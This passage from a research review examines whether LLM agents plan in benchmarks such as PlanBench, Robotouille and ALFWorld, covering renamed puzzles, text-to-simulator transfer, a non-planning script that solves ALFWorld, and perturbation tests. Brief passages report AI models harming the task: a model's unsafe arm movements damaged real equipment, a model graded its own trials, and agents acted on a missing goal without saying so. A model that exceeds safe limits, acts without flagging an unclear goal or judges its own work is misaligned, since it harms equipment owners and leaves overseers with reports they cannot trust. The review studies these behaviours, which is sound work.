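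| 100% | 40.0% |

The problems, their rules and their shortest plans stayed the same, so the change of names alone explains the fall from 27 solved problems to 16. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed commands and more actions whose preconditions didn't hold. GPT-4o failed in the same ways in Robotouille.

Newer models depend much less on the names. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains and replaced all the names with random strings. These problems are much harder than PlanBench's. PlanBench's Blocksworld puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new set's have up to 477 blocks.

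| | Solved with normal names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (a planning program) | 234 | 234 | none |

With normal names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 planning competition. Without them, it solved 14 fewer than before and was almost level with Scorpion Maidu, though a drop that small could be chance. It also used more reasoning to get these results, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

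Renaming doesn't remove all prior knowledge. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often recognised a puzzle from its structure, as it did with Blocksworld and three other domains. But in the four domains it never recognised, it lost only seven problems in total, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

Little difficulty remains on PlanBench itself. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested four of its problem sets, two of which use disguised names. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% without special help, and its scores on the four sets differed by only about a percentage point. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own but reached 100% on three of the four sets with the paper's PDDL-based method.

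#### What this implies for the kitchen

The strongest models can plan from stated rules even when the names are unfamiliar, so if they failed under Robotouille's one-item rule, a general inability to use rules from a prompt would be an unlikely explanation. That explanation is harder to rule out for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1, from the same family, solved none of the renamed problems, and GPT-4o probably also relied heavily on what it already knew.

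Renaming removes prior knowledge, though, whereas Robotouille contradicts it. A model has no particular expectations about what "attack" does to blocks, so nothing competes with the stated rule, but it has strong expectations about "cut the onion" and must override them to follow Robotouille's rule. A model might do well at one and badly at the other, as in the rain experiment, where added facts caused fewer errors than contradictory ones.

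Some renamed puzzles come closer to a contradiction. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses twenty sets of replacement names for the block actions. Several sets are nonsense words, but one is "chop", "serve", "season" and "taste". A model solving that puzzle has to ignore the usual meanings of these words. Comparing scores on the nonsense and cooking sets would show how much a misleading association lowers scores beyond the loss of a helpful one.

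### The same kitchen with two sets of rules

The most direct test would run the same agent in the same kitchens twice, once with realistic rules and once with altered ones.

Ye and colleagues did something similar in ALFWorld. They made three altered copies of the 274 test games, one of which changed what the agent had to do before it could use certain objects. For example, the agent might have to clear a receptacle that originally accepted objects directly, which is close to Robotouille's one-item rule. An agent trained only to complete tasks succeeded substantially less often across the altered games. The success rate of an agent trained to explore fell much less, especially when it could look around before starting.

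That experiment doesn't settle the dispute. The agents didn't know that anything had changed, so it tested whether they could discover new rules rather than whether they would follow stated ones. They had also trained on the original ALFWorld games, so the habits that misled them may have come from those games and not from general knowledge about houses. Some of the changes were also realistic, such as a container that starts closed instead of open.

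Researchers could better test the effect of differing rules in Robotouille, because they can edit its rules in a file. One set of kitchens would keep the one-item rule, and an otherwise identical set would let the robot use a station holding more than one item. The prompt for each set would state its rules.

Dropping the one-item rule also makes the task easier, so the two versions are hard to compare. If a bun is on the cutting board, the rule adds three steps: pick up the bun, walk to an empty table and put it down. The extra steps would give even an agent with no knowledge of real kitchens more chances to make a mistake. Setting the step limit separately for each version, as Robotouille does, allows for the longer plan but not for these extra chances.

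A third set of kitchens would solve this. It would keep the one-item rule but give it a sensible reason:

| Version | What the prompt tells the agent | Rule in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | A cutting board can hold several vegetables | Crowded stations work |
| Altered | A cutting board must hold a single item before you can cut | One item per station |
| Altered, with a reason | The slicing machine has one slot, so it takes one vegetable at a time | One item per station |

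The two altered versions would have the same states, valid actions and shortest plans, and would differ only in wording, as in Debnath and colleagues' renamed puzzles. If agents broke the rule much less often with the slicing machine, their knowledge of cutting boards probably caused the original failures. If they broke it equally often, the cause would more likely be poor lookahead or a failure to notice what is on the station.

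The difference in scores between the realistic version and the version with the slicing machine would show how much the rule lowers scores when nothing about it is strange. This part of the loss would clearly come from planning.

The result would show why agents break the rule, but not whether the mistake counts as a planning failure. Someone who thinks planning includes overriding habits when the prompt requires it would still call every violation a planning failure, though they would know that a different kind of training might fix it.

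The experiment would need more kitchens than the earlier ones. Suppose the true success rates in two versions are 30% and 40%. With n separate kitchens per version, the standard error of the difference is √((0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / n). For the ten-point gap to be twice its standard error, n has to be about 180, six times the 30 kitchens in the added-rules experiment. Robotouille's generator can produce that many, and using the same layouts in every version would reduce the number needed. Counting how often each agent breaks the rule would also help, because an agent may visit several stations in one kitchen and can follow or break the rule at each visit.

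## Does success in a text environment carry over to a simulated or physical one?

Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld to answer this question, so they paired every text game with a matching task in a 3D simulator. When their own agent, BUTLER, moved from text to the simulator, its success rate fell by more than half.

### BUTLER's three parts

- **A text policy.** This is the part that plays the text games. It reads the goal and the observations and writes a command, such as "heat mug 1 with microwave 1".
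- **An object detector.** In the simulator, a neural network called Mask R-CNN finds the objects in the camera image. A template turns its findings into a sentence like "On table 1, you see a mug 1", so the policy reads the same kind of text in both worlds.
- **A low-level controller.** This turns each command into small movements. For "go to microwave 1", a path-finding program looks up the shortest route on a map of the room and outputs a series of steps and turns. To pick something up, the controller sends the simulator the object's outline in the image, and the simulator does the grasping.

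Shridhar and colleagues trained BUTLER's policy only on text games and its detector on 50,000 images from the training rooms, then ran BUTLER in the simulator without further training. The map helped considerably because it gave BUTLER the position of all the furniture before the episode started.

### What each drop isolates

These are the success rates of the agent trained on all six task types:

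| Test | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text games | 40% | 35% |
| Simulator with perfect perception and navigation | 37% | 26% |
| Simulator with BUTLER's own detector and controller | 19% | 10% |
| The same, with goals worded by people | 8% | 3% |

In the second row, the software tells the agent exactly which objects are in view and teleports it to its destination. The remaining differences from the text games are physical, such as a large pot not fitting in the microwave. The ALFWorld paper also attributes this drop to detection errors and collisions, but perfect perception and teleporting should rule out both. This agent loses only about four games in the seen rooms and 12 in the unseen ones, and chance could explain either loss.

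Success rates fell much more for agents trained on a single task type. The Cool & Place agent solved 91% of the unseen text games but only 27% of the matching simulator tasks, even with perfect perception. Cooling an object takes one command in text but several physical actions in the simulator, and any of these can fail. Shridhar and colleagues don't report which actions failed.

The drop from the second row to the third comes from the detector and the controller. If the detector misses a mug, the sentence leaves it out and the policy has no cue to look there again. The controller follows each route open-loop, so it doesn't correct course after a collision.

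The text training still mattered. In the simulator, BUTLER solved 19% of the seen tasks and 10% of the unseen ones, while an identical network that learned from recorded expert games without playing any itself solved 6% and 5%.

### Training in text or in the simulator

Agents might do better if they trained in the simulator from the start, since so much goes wrong there. Shridhar and colleagues trained three agents for 50,000 episodes each and tested them in the simulator with perfect perception and navigation.

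| Training | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms | Training speed (episodes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 33.6% | 23.1% | 0.9 |
| Text only | 27.1% | 34.3% | 6.1 |
| 75% text, 25% simulator | 21.4% | 23.1% | 0.7 |

The text-trained agent did better in unseen rooms and finished its training in about two hours instead of 15.

The earlier drops follow one agent from an easier world to a harder one, whereas this experiment compares different agents in the harder world, so the results are consistent. A text-trained agent can fail in the simulator at many tasks it solved in text and still beat an agent that trained in the simulator. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that text lets the agent focus on learning the task because it doesn't have to deal with physical failures, including those of the expert it imitates. The simulator-trained agent did better in the rooms it had practised in,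 which fits their view that it overfitted to them.

The advantage in unseen rooms is less certain than the advantage in speed. The gap is 46 games won against 31, about two standard errors, and the paper reports each agent's peak score. The text-trained agent in the earlier table scored only 26% in unseen rooms, under what appear to be the same test conditions. If 26% is typical, the advantage is only three percentage points.

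Shridhar and colleagues also trained two agents that received image features instead of sentences. One solved 10.0% of the seen tasks and 6.0% of the unseen ones, and the other solved 11.4% and 4.5%. BUTLER solved 18.8% and 10.1%.

### Goals worded by people

BUTLER was trained only on goals generated from templates. Goals written by people contain 66 verbs and 189 nouns that the templates never use, such as "chill" and "rag". The effect of this unfamiliar wording depended on the task. In unseen rooms, the Clean & Place agent scored 22% with both kinds of goals, while the Heat & Place agent fell from 16% with template goals to 5% with human-written ones.

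Some of this loss may come from errors in the instructions. Crowd workers wrote ALFRED's commands by watching demonstrations and guessing their purpose. Jang (2025), in *Revisiting ALFRED*, used OpenAI's o1-preview to look for mistakes in the commands for ALFRED's validation tasks, which are the source of ALFWorld's test games. In one example, the demonstration shows an egg going into the microwave but the command names a potato, so an agent that followed the command would fail.

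Of the 820 commands for seen rooms, 176 misidentified an object, 160 gave a wrong or unclear location, and 128 described the steps incorrectly. One command can contain several errors, so between 21% and 57% of the commands have at least one. These counts depend on a language model's judgement, and ALFWorld leaves out some of ALFRED's task types, so the share among BUTLER's goals may differ.

Jang then wrote corrected commands with the model's help, checked them by hand, and reworded each one in several ways. Language models saw 14 solved examples and then had to write a whole plan from the command alone, without images. The simulator teleported the agent to each object.

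| Version of the command | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected ("Put the cloth in the bathtub basin") | 75.2% | 69.7% |
| Different verb | 71.5% | 66.9% |
| Different words for objects and places | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| Background sentence, then an indirect request | 58.7% | 57.8% |
| The indirect request alone | 19.2% | 20.1% |
| Korean translation | 59.6% | 69.7% |

Simple rewording made little difference. The models did worse when they had to combine two sentences, such as one saying that the household keeps cloths in the bathtub and another asking for the cloth to go in "the usual spot". Scores were low without the first sentence, but this doesn't show poor planning, because the models had no way to know where the usual spot was and couldn't ask.

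Even with the corrected commands, Jang attributed 66% of the failures to navigation or manipulation and 34% to bad plans. The agents were open-loop, so one blocked movement could make a sensible plan fail.

### ALFWorld from images

Several recent agents play ALFWorld from camera images. They still choose high-level commands such as "go to the fridge", so this version tests whether an agent can see what is in the room but not whether it can control a robot's movements. Xu, Zheng and Mu (2026), in *RoboAgent*, list scores for both versions:

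| Agent | Images | Text, unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without training | 24.0% | 83.6% |
| SEEA-R1, a training method for 7B models | 36.0% | 85.1% |
| RoboAgent, a 3B model | 77.6% | 94.0% |

RoboAgent's scores are the most informative because the same trained model produced both the text and image results. Xu and colleagues trained it on images, using information that the simulator normally hides from the agent, such as where every object is and why an action failed, then replaced the images with text and tested it again without further training. Its skills carried over well to text, so most of the 16-point gap probably comes from the difficulty of seeing rather than of deciding what to do. From images, it solved 92% of the Pick & Place games but only 57% of the Cool & Place ones.

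Wei and colleagues also tested agents that received only images. GPT-4o solved 42% of the games, and the 7B models they trained with reinforcement learning peaked at 8% to 16%. GPT-4o's two image scores, 24% and 42%, show that the set-up matters as much with images as it does with text. But both are far below its text scores, and 7B models trained on text have reached about 91%.

### Language models that control robot arms

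A physical robot also has to move its gripper to the right place. Until recently, a language model in a robot system usually chose the next step and left the movements to a specialised program. Researchers have now tested language models that choose the gripper's positions themselves.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested three language models on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of trials, more than any of the 40 specialised robot policies on the public leaderboard at the time. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% with the same controls. GPT-5.4, the predecessor of GPT-5.5, had already solved every ALFWorld game in TALES, so a model can probably do very well at household tasks in text and still be almost unable to move objects on a simulated robot.

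GPT-6 Astra also made a correct decision but failed to carry it out. In a mahjong task, it picked out the tile that matched its opponent's play, but its success rate was 0%, compared with 90% for the best specialised policy. Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-6 Astra on real robot arms, where its unsafe movements damaged the equipment.

In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine frontier models on a real two-armed robot. The models had 40 actions to complete tasks such as stacking bowls or putting objects in a safe. The best models averaged 45% to 48%, with partial credit for finished stages. Leet and colleagues found that the models usually identified the right next step and how to recover from a failed action, but ran out of actions or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper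 on nothing in 64% of its grasp attempts, compared with 32% to 39% for several stronger models. GPT-6 Astra graded all the trials, including its own, which is a weakness of the study.

Control is improving quickly. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65% on RoboDojo in November, compared with 42% for the best specialised policy. Relative to what their overall ability predicted, the three language models in the analysis scored 12 points higher on open-ended tasks, seven points lower on precision tasks and nine points lower on long tasks. The lower scores on long tasks don't necessarily indicate poor planning, because each extra movement is another chance to drop something.

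An earlier test on physical robots had similar results with a model that only planned. In *Vision-Language-Policy Model for Dynamic Robot Task Planning* (2025), a fine-tuned model planned tasks for a four-legged robot and a household robot. Most failures came from perception or execution and less than 10% from planning errors, so a better planner would have prevented few of them.

### Do text scores predict robot performance?

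No published study appears to have compared models' ALFWorld or Robotouille scores with their success on a robot. Robotouille has no matching version in a 3D simulator or a physical kitchen, so nobody can repeat BUTLER's transfer test with it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues write that systems like these must also be evaluated with real people, and suggest using Robotouille as an online platform where people and agents cook together. They add that language models need to become cheaper and faster before robots can use them, especially for long tasks, where the growing transcript makes every step more expensive.

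The closest studies compare robot performance with tests of vision and physical understanding, and they disagree. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned open models that read both images and text into robot policies by adding the same small control module to each one and training it on robot data. A model's general ability poorly predicted how well it controlled a simulated robot. Kosmos-2, an older model, outperformed Qwen2.5-VL in some environments. Extra training on skills such as pointing at objects or estimating depth didn't reliably help. The part of the model that processes images limited performance more than the part that processes language, which is a reason to doubt that a text-only test would predict robot performance well.

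*Robobench* (2025) combined its own scores for eight models with results from the same training procedure and found that some abilities predicted control, though which ones depended on the benchmark. Reasoning about what the model perceives mattered most on one, and knowing what an object can be used for on the other.

*ManipBench* (2025) has the strongest evidence that a written test can predict performance on a real robot. Models' scores on its multiple-choice questions about handling objects had a correlation of 0.889 with success on seven real-world tasks. The reported p-value implies that the comparison included only about eight models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.98. The questions also test manipulation itself, which ALFWorld reduces to a single command.

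A similar study of ALFWorld would now be hard to run with the strongest models. Most of the top models in TALES solved every ALFWorld game, and identical scores can't predict which model will do better on a robot. Researchers would need weaker models, a harder text environment, or a measure that still varies between the best agents, such as the number of wasted steps.

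## Does a high ALFWorld score show that an agent plans?

An agent that solves nearly every ALFWorld game seems to plan well. Closed drawers and cabinets hide the objects, and the state changes as the agent works, so an agent that finishes its task must have searched for the object and kept track of what it did.

The GiG method stores the states of the environment as graphs. With the open model Qwen3, it solved 97% of the 134 unseen games, compared with 89% for ReCAP and 61% for ReAct. Li and colleagues describe ALFWorld as a benchmark in which the agent has to actively explore containers, and they credit GiG's score to how it combines the agent's observations into one graph.

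A high ALFWorld score is evidence of planning only if an agent can't finish the tasks without searching and tracking. In support of that premise, Shridhar and colleagues report that an agent given no visual or textual feedback solved 0% of the tasks, and they conclude that memorising action sequences is not a workable strategy.

The test took place in the 3D simulator, where BUTLER solved only 10.1% of the unseen tasks, so even a partly successful strategy might have scored close to zero. The agent also received no information from the environment, not even a list of valid actions, so the result suggests that an agent needs some information but doesn't show how much.

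### A script that solves every unseen game

Chen and Chen measured how little information is enough. They wrote a program called Patrol, which plays ALFWorld as follows:

1. It starts with a table of how often each kind of object lay in each kind of receptacle in the training games.
2. It visits the receptacles in that order, beginning with the likeliest kind, and opens any that are closed.
3. At each stop it checks one fact, which is whether the object it needs is there.
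4. When it finds the object, it runs a fixed sequence for the task type, such as take, heat, place.

In a game with the goal "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet", Patrol checked cabinets 6, 5 and 4, found a bowl in cabinet 4, cleaned it and put it away. This took ten steps.

Patrol solved all 134 unseen games in 9.7 steps on average, and 138 of the 140 seen games in 11.4. ALFWorld's rule-based expert solved 90.3% of the unseen games and 83.6% of the seen ones, even though it can read facts that the game hides from an agent. The trained agent that solved 131 unseen games took 14.7 steps on average.

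Both of Patrol's failures were in unusual rooms. In one, a ladle was on the dining table, which the training counts ranked behind 27 cabinets. If all the cabinets were closed, visiting and opening them would take 54 commands, more than the limit of 50. In the other, the script was at a drawer that shared its location with a desk. The game returned "Nothing happens" when the script tried to go to the desk, so the script never searched it.

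Patrol doesn't compare alternatives or predict the results of its actions. Chen and Chen did the planning when they wrote the sequence for each task type. Researchers run programs like this, called scripted references, to find out how little a benchmark requires.

Chen and Chen describe ALFWorld as solvable "open-loop", but they use the term more loosely than usual. Patrol is a closed-loop agent in the usual sense, because its next command depends on one yes-or-no answer at each stop, which is whether the object is there. Its perfect score therefore doesn't contradict the 0% score of the agent without feedback.

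### How much a success can prove

The effect of such a script on the usual argument can be put as a formula. Suppose an agent either plans or follows a routine. After it solves a game, the odds that it plans are

odds before × P(success if it plans) / P(success if it follows a routine)

If the agent could be following a routine as good as Patrol, which always solves the game, then success is no more likely for an agent that plans than for one that follows the routine. Solving the game therefore gives no reason to think that the agent plans. If the only available routine solved 40% of games, one success could multiply the odds that the agent plans by up to 2.5 (1/0.4).

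A high ALFWorld score is weaker evidence of planning when the agent could have a better routine. An agent trained on thousands of ALFWorld games has had plenty of chances to learn where bowls usually are and what to do with them. A model that has never trained on the game has to rely on general knowledge for both. Its routine will probably be worse than Patrol's, so the same score is somewhat stronger evidence that it plans.

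Patrol's success also depends on the regularity of the rooms. Li and colleagues left GiG's memory of past runs out of their ALFWorld tests because they expected random object placement to make old games a poor guide to new ones. That may be true of exact locations, but the kind of receptacle an object is in is predictable enough that a table of frequencies beat every agent they tested. Chen and Chen acknowledge that their script would fail on a benchmark with less regular layouts.

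### Playing from the action list alone

The list of valid actions includes a "take" command for the target object only when it is within reach, so Chen and Chen made a second version of Patrol that ignores the observations and reads only the list. It also solved every unseen game, again in 9.7 steps.

They then added decoys, false "take" commands for the target object at every receptacle. The version that reads the list fell to 18.7%. It solved none of the heating or Pick Two & Place games, because it treated the decoy at the first receptacle it visited as the real object. The version that reads observations still solved every game.

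The agents that Yao and colleagues trained on coded text also did well when choosing actions from a list, but they had memorised individual games. Patrol succeeds in rooms that weren't in its training data.

In another test, each attempt to take, heat, clean or place something had a 30% chance of failing, which left the state unchanged and made the game print "Nothing happens". Patrol's success rate fell from 100% to 33.6%. This is about what one would expect, because a task with three such actions has no failures 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the time.

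Adding one rule, to repeat any action that gets the reply "Nothing happens", brought Patrol back to 100%, with an average game of 11.4 steps instead of 9.7. Normal ALFWorld games don't test whether an agent can notice a failed action and retry it, since an action whose preconditions hold always works and an agent can succeed without checking the result.

### What the trained agents use

The scripts show what the benchmark requires, but a trained agent may do more than that. Chen and Chen tested six open models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and versions of these that other researchers had trained on ALFWorld with reinforcement learning. Each agent's prompt contained the task, the last two steps, the current observation and the list of valid actions.

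The agents played the unseen games under these conditions:

- **Empty observations.** The prompt has no observations but keeps the true list.
- **Decoys.** The list contains false "take" commands at every receptacle.
- **Both.** The observations are empty and the list contains decoys.
- **Random failures.** Actions fail 30% of the time, as in the test of Patrol.
- **Hints.** The task names a receptacle that holds the object (true hint) or doesn't (false hint).

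| Success rate | 7B, untrained | 7B with GiGPO | 1.5B with GRPO | 1.5B with GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 18.7% | 91.8% | 60.5% | 79.1% |
| Empty observations | 9.7% | 74.6% | 18.7% | 52.2% |
| Decoys | 19.4% | 83.6% | 49.3% | 61.2% |
| Both | 8.2% | 23.9% | 6.7% | 25.4% |
| Random failures | 10.4% | 87.3% | 52.2% | 67.2% |
| True hint | 36.6% | 99.3% | 77.6% | 91.8% |
| False hint | 3.0% | 64.9% | 38.8% | 61.9% |

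The 7B model trained with GiGPO solved 100 of the 134 ALFWorld games when every observation was empty, compared with 123 normally. With decoys but normal observations, it solved 112. With decoys and empty observations together, it solved 32, so it normally uses both sources and can rely on either one when the other is missing or misleading.

The score was still 32 rather than zero, probably because the rest of the command list was accurate. For example, "clean bowl 1 with sinkbasin 1" appears only if the agent has the bowl, so an agent that tried a decoy could check the list to see whether it had worked.

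With the true hint, which gave a location of the object, the 7B model failed only one game. Nearly all its failures without the hint therefore came from looking in the wrong places rather than from mistakes in later steps.

The model won 36 fewer games with the false hint. It went to the named receptacle first in every game, which is reasonable for an agent that trusts its instructions. A good searcher would then notice the mistake and look elsewhere, losing a step or two. Chen and Chen don't explain why the model did so much worse than that. Its short memory may be the reason, because the hint stays in the prompt for the whole game, while the record of having checked the receptacle disappears after two steps.

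### Measuring responsiveness

Success rates don't show how an agent reacts to a single piece of information, so Chen and Chen also measured this directly. They took 1,376 states from games that the expert had solved and edited them so that the correct next action changed. There were four kinds of edit:

- adding the target object to a receptacle that didn't have it
- removing the target object from where it was
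- replacing the reply to a successful action with "Nothing happens"
- showing a closed receptacle as open and empty

They made each edit in the observation only, in the list only, or in both. The responsiveness to an edit is

R = σ × [P(action A after the edit) − P(action A before the edit)]

A is the action whose correctness the edit changes. The sign σ is +1 if the edit makes A right and −1 if it makes A wrong. R is 1 for an agent that follows the edit completely and 0 for one that ignores it.

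Suppose the task requires a bowl, and the agent has just opened a cabinet with only a plate in it. The edit adds a bowl, so A is "take bowl 1". Chen and Chen sample eight answers for each version. If the agent takes the bowl in none of the answers before the edit and in four after it, R = 4/8 − 0/8 = 0.5.

The 7B model with GiGPO averaged 0.50 for edits to the observation, 0.25 for edits to the list and 0.69 for edits to both. The 1.5B model with GiGPO averaged 0.24, 0.44 and 0.72, so it relied more on the list. The figures for edits to both are the easiest to interpret, because if only the observation changes, the agent sees a bowl but the list has no action for taking it, and it isn't obvious what the agent should do.

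Training made the agents more attentive overall, since the untrained 7B model averaged only 0.32 for edits to both. But it generally didn't teach them to react to apparent failures. When a successful action appeared to have failed, the trained 7B model's responsiveness was 0.03, compared with 0.01 before training. Of the six models, only the one trained with GRPO reacted much more often (0.30). This fits the evidence from ALIGN that agents often misread "Nothing happens".

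The same weakness appeared in full games. After a random failure, the 7B model immediately repeated the action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still solved 87.3% of the games, far more than the script without a check, because it usually detected the problem later, when the next action it needed wasn't available. The delay added an average of 7.4 steps per game. The agent was more flexible than a fixed routine, but a script with one extra rule did better.

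### The examples in the prompt

A ReAct agent hasn't trained on ALFWorld's games, but its prompt contains two solved games of the same task type as the one it must play. These examples could supply the routine. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested this by changing the examples but not the games. They ran the GPT-3.5 models on all 134 unseen games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60.

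| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the same task type (original ReAct) | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| One from another task type | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60.0% |
| Both from another task type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced by an uninformative phrase | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
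| Two failed commands added | 43.3% | 47.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% |

When both examples came from another task type, every model's success rate fell almost to zero. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating the examples instead of reasoning about the task.

Part of this collapse has a simpler explanation. The ReAct prompt doesn't describe the commands, so the agent has to learn them from the examples. In this experiment, an agent given a heating task saw two Pick & Place games, which never use the heating command. It could have planned correctly and still failed because it didn't know the command.

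Verma and colleagues ran another test that avoids this problem. They gave GPT-3.5 Instruct examples of putting one object somewhere and asked it to put two objects there. The agent needs the same commands and only has to do the job twice, yet its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. The test set has just 17 Pick Two & Place games, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. This is better evidence that the model was copying the structure of the examples.

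The evidence about the content of the thoughts is mixed. Uninformative thoughts made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models, and GPT-4 scored higher with them. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four, fell from 34 solved games to 18. Verma and colleagues say their results refute the claim that task-specific reasoning is the source of ReAct's performance, which seems too strong given Claude's result. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) later published the study in a journal under the title *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*

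Results on Robotouille also depend on the solved example the agent is given, as with the cheeseburger and the hamburger. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues add that this example is an optimal, error-free run, so the agent never sees how to recover from a mistake and continues "in an open-loop manner" after making one.

The last row of the table supports this explanation. When Verma and colleagues added two failed commands to the examples, each followed by the reply "Nothing happens", GPT-4's score rose from 23.3% to 50.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 27.6% to 43.3%. The other two models' scores hardly changed.

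These four models are now old. In TALES, most of the best models solved every ALFWorld game without seeing any solved examples, so dependence on similar examples can't explain the scores of the strongest current models.

### Agents that ignore a changed task

An agent that follows a routine may not need to read its goal closely either. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task mid-game with the meaningless text "xxxx". The agent could still see its earlier actions, the current observation and the available actions, and the prompt allowed it to ask the user a question instead of acting.

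GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, took an action in 81.3% of its ALFWorld answers and asked about the task in the other 18.7%. When the next step was obvious, such as opening a closed safe after carrying a phone to it, the model acted 99.7% of the time. When it still had to choose an object or a place, it acted 28.9% of the time.

Acting without a goal can be reasonable, because the earlier actions are a clue to what the user wanted and opening a safe does no harm. But the model mentioned that something was missing in only 2.7% of the answers in which it acted, compared with 91.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

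Liu and colleagues also ran whole games with a damaged task description. In ALFWorld, they cut the description down to keywords, so "put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf".

| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full task | Damaged task, no questions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 84.0% | 35.3% |

In ALFWorld the damage made no real difference, because the two words almost determine what to do. In ScienceWorld the edit removed a rule that the agent needed, such as which box to use for which result. The model did worse there even when it could ask questions, scoring 52.0%, and it asked none in 79% of those episodes. ALFWorld's six task types leave so little to interpret that a high score there is almost no evidence that an agent attends carefully to the goal.

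Liu and colleagues also replaced the task with a different but complete one for which the recorded next action was wrong, and measured how often models still chose that action. Before training on recorded games, Qwen3-8B chose it in 0.6% of its ALFWorld answers. After training, it did so in 14.3%. For Ministral-8B, another small open model, the figure rose from 6.0% to 55.0%.

An agent can restate a goal and still not follow it. In one case, a version of Qwen3-8B that had learned to restate the task before acting wrote "put two cellphone in safe", then put the phone in a drawer.

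Liu and colleagues suggest that imitation training causes this. If a recorded agent is standing at a shelf with a book in its hand, a model can predict the next action correctly without using the goal. Training rewards the correct prediction whether or not the model used the goal.

### Are the tests unfair to the agents?

Chen and Chen raise the possibility that the agents fail these tests only because they have never met anything like them. Normal ALFWorld games have no decoys, random failures or empty observations. They suggest training a control agent on altered games, which would show whether the original agents can't use the information or have just never needed to. Another limitation is that they ran each game only once per agent.

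A drop in score doesn't show that a model can't plan, because a good planner might also be confused by an unfamiliar prompt. This objection applies to the 7B model's fall to 23.9% with empty observations and decoys, and to the 27-point loss from a false hint.

The objection doesn't apply to the results in which agents succeeded. An unfamiliar prompt can't help an agent, so the 74.6% success rate with empty observations must come from the list and the agent's existing habits. The scripts weren't trained, so narrow training can't explain their results. ALFWorld can still be solved with one fact per stop, whatever we conclude from the altered games.

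### Do the results apply to stronger models?

The largest model in Chen and Chen's tests has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2024. The top models on TALES are far more capable, and no published study has run the same tests on them, so the objection holds for the findings about agents' behavior, such as their low responsiveness to failures.

Some evidence suggests that larger models share the general tendency. GPT-5.6 Sol kept acting without a goal, as described above. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of other benchmarks and checked whether agents used them. In 97.5% of its attempts on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks with simulated phone apps, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw a note that a certain command would return the solution. It used the command in 0.5% of its attempts.

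Engländer and colleagues interpret this result as a lack of curiosity, but an agent might also leave a planted solution alone because using it looks like cheating. They found that more reasoning raised the share of runs in which the model opened the solution from 11% to 37% on a set of terminal tasks.

Strong models have also shown on other tests that they can plan. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched a dedicated planning program on problems with meaningless names. Such a model may well plan when it plays ALFWorld too, but its ALFWorld score is little evidence of that, whatever the model's size, because Patrol, a script that doesn't plan, gets a perfect score.

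### Is ALFWorld still useful for training?

ALFWorld can be useful for training even if it isn't a good test of planning. It runs fast, scores games automatically and has thousands of training games. A model can use it to learn to issue valid commands, avoid loops and complete the tasks it starts. The responsiveness figures support using it this way, because the trained 7B model reacted to changes in its surroundings about twice as often as the untrained one.

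The defence holds, but with a limit. Training reinforces whatever is enough to win, and an agent can win in ALFWorld without checking whether its actions worked. The trained agents therefore learned to look for the object but not to check for failures. Chen and Chen's random failures would make checking necessary, so training on games that include them might teach agents to check.

Liu and colleagues tried something similar for the goal. During training on recorded games, they compared how well the model predicted the recorded answer when given the true task and when given a similar but different one. They added a penalty whenever this difference was smaller than before training. On task types that Qwen3-8B hadn't trained on, its success rate rose from 54.9% to 59.4% in ALFWorld and from 25.4% to 32.3% in ScienceWorld. The ALFWorld gain is about the size of the variation between training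 runs, while the ScienceWorld gain is clearly larger.
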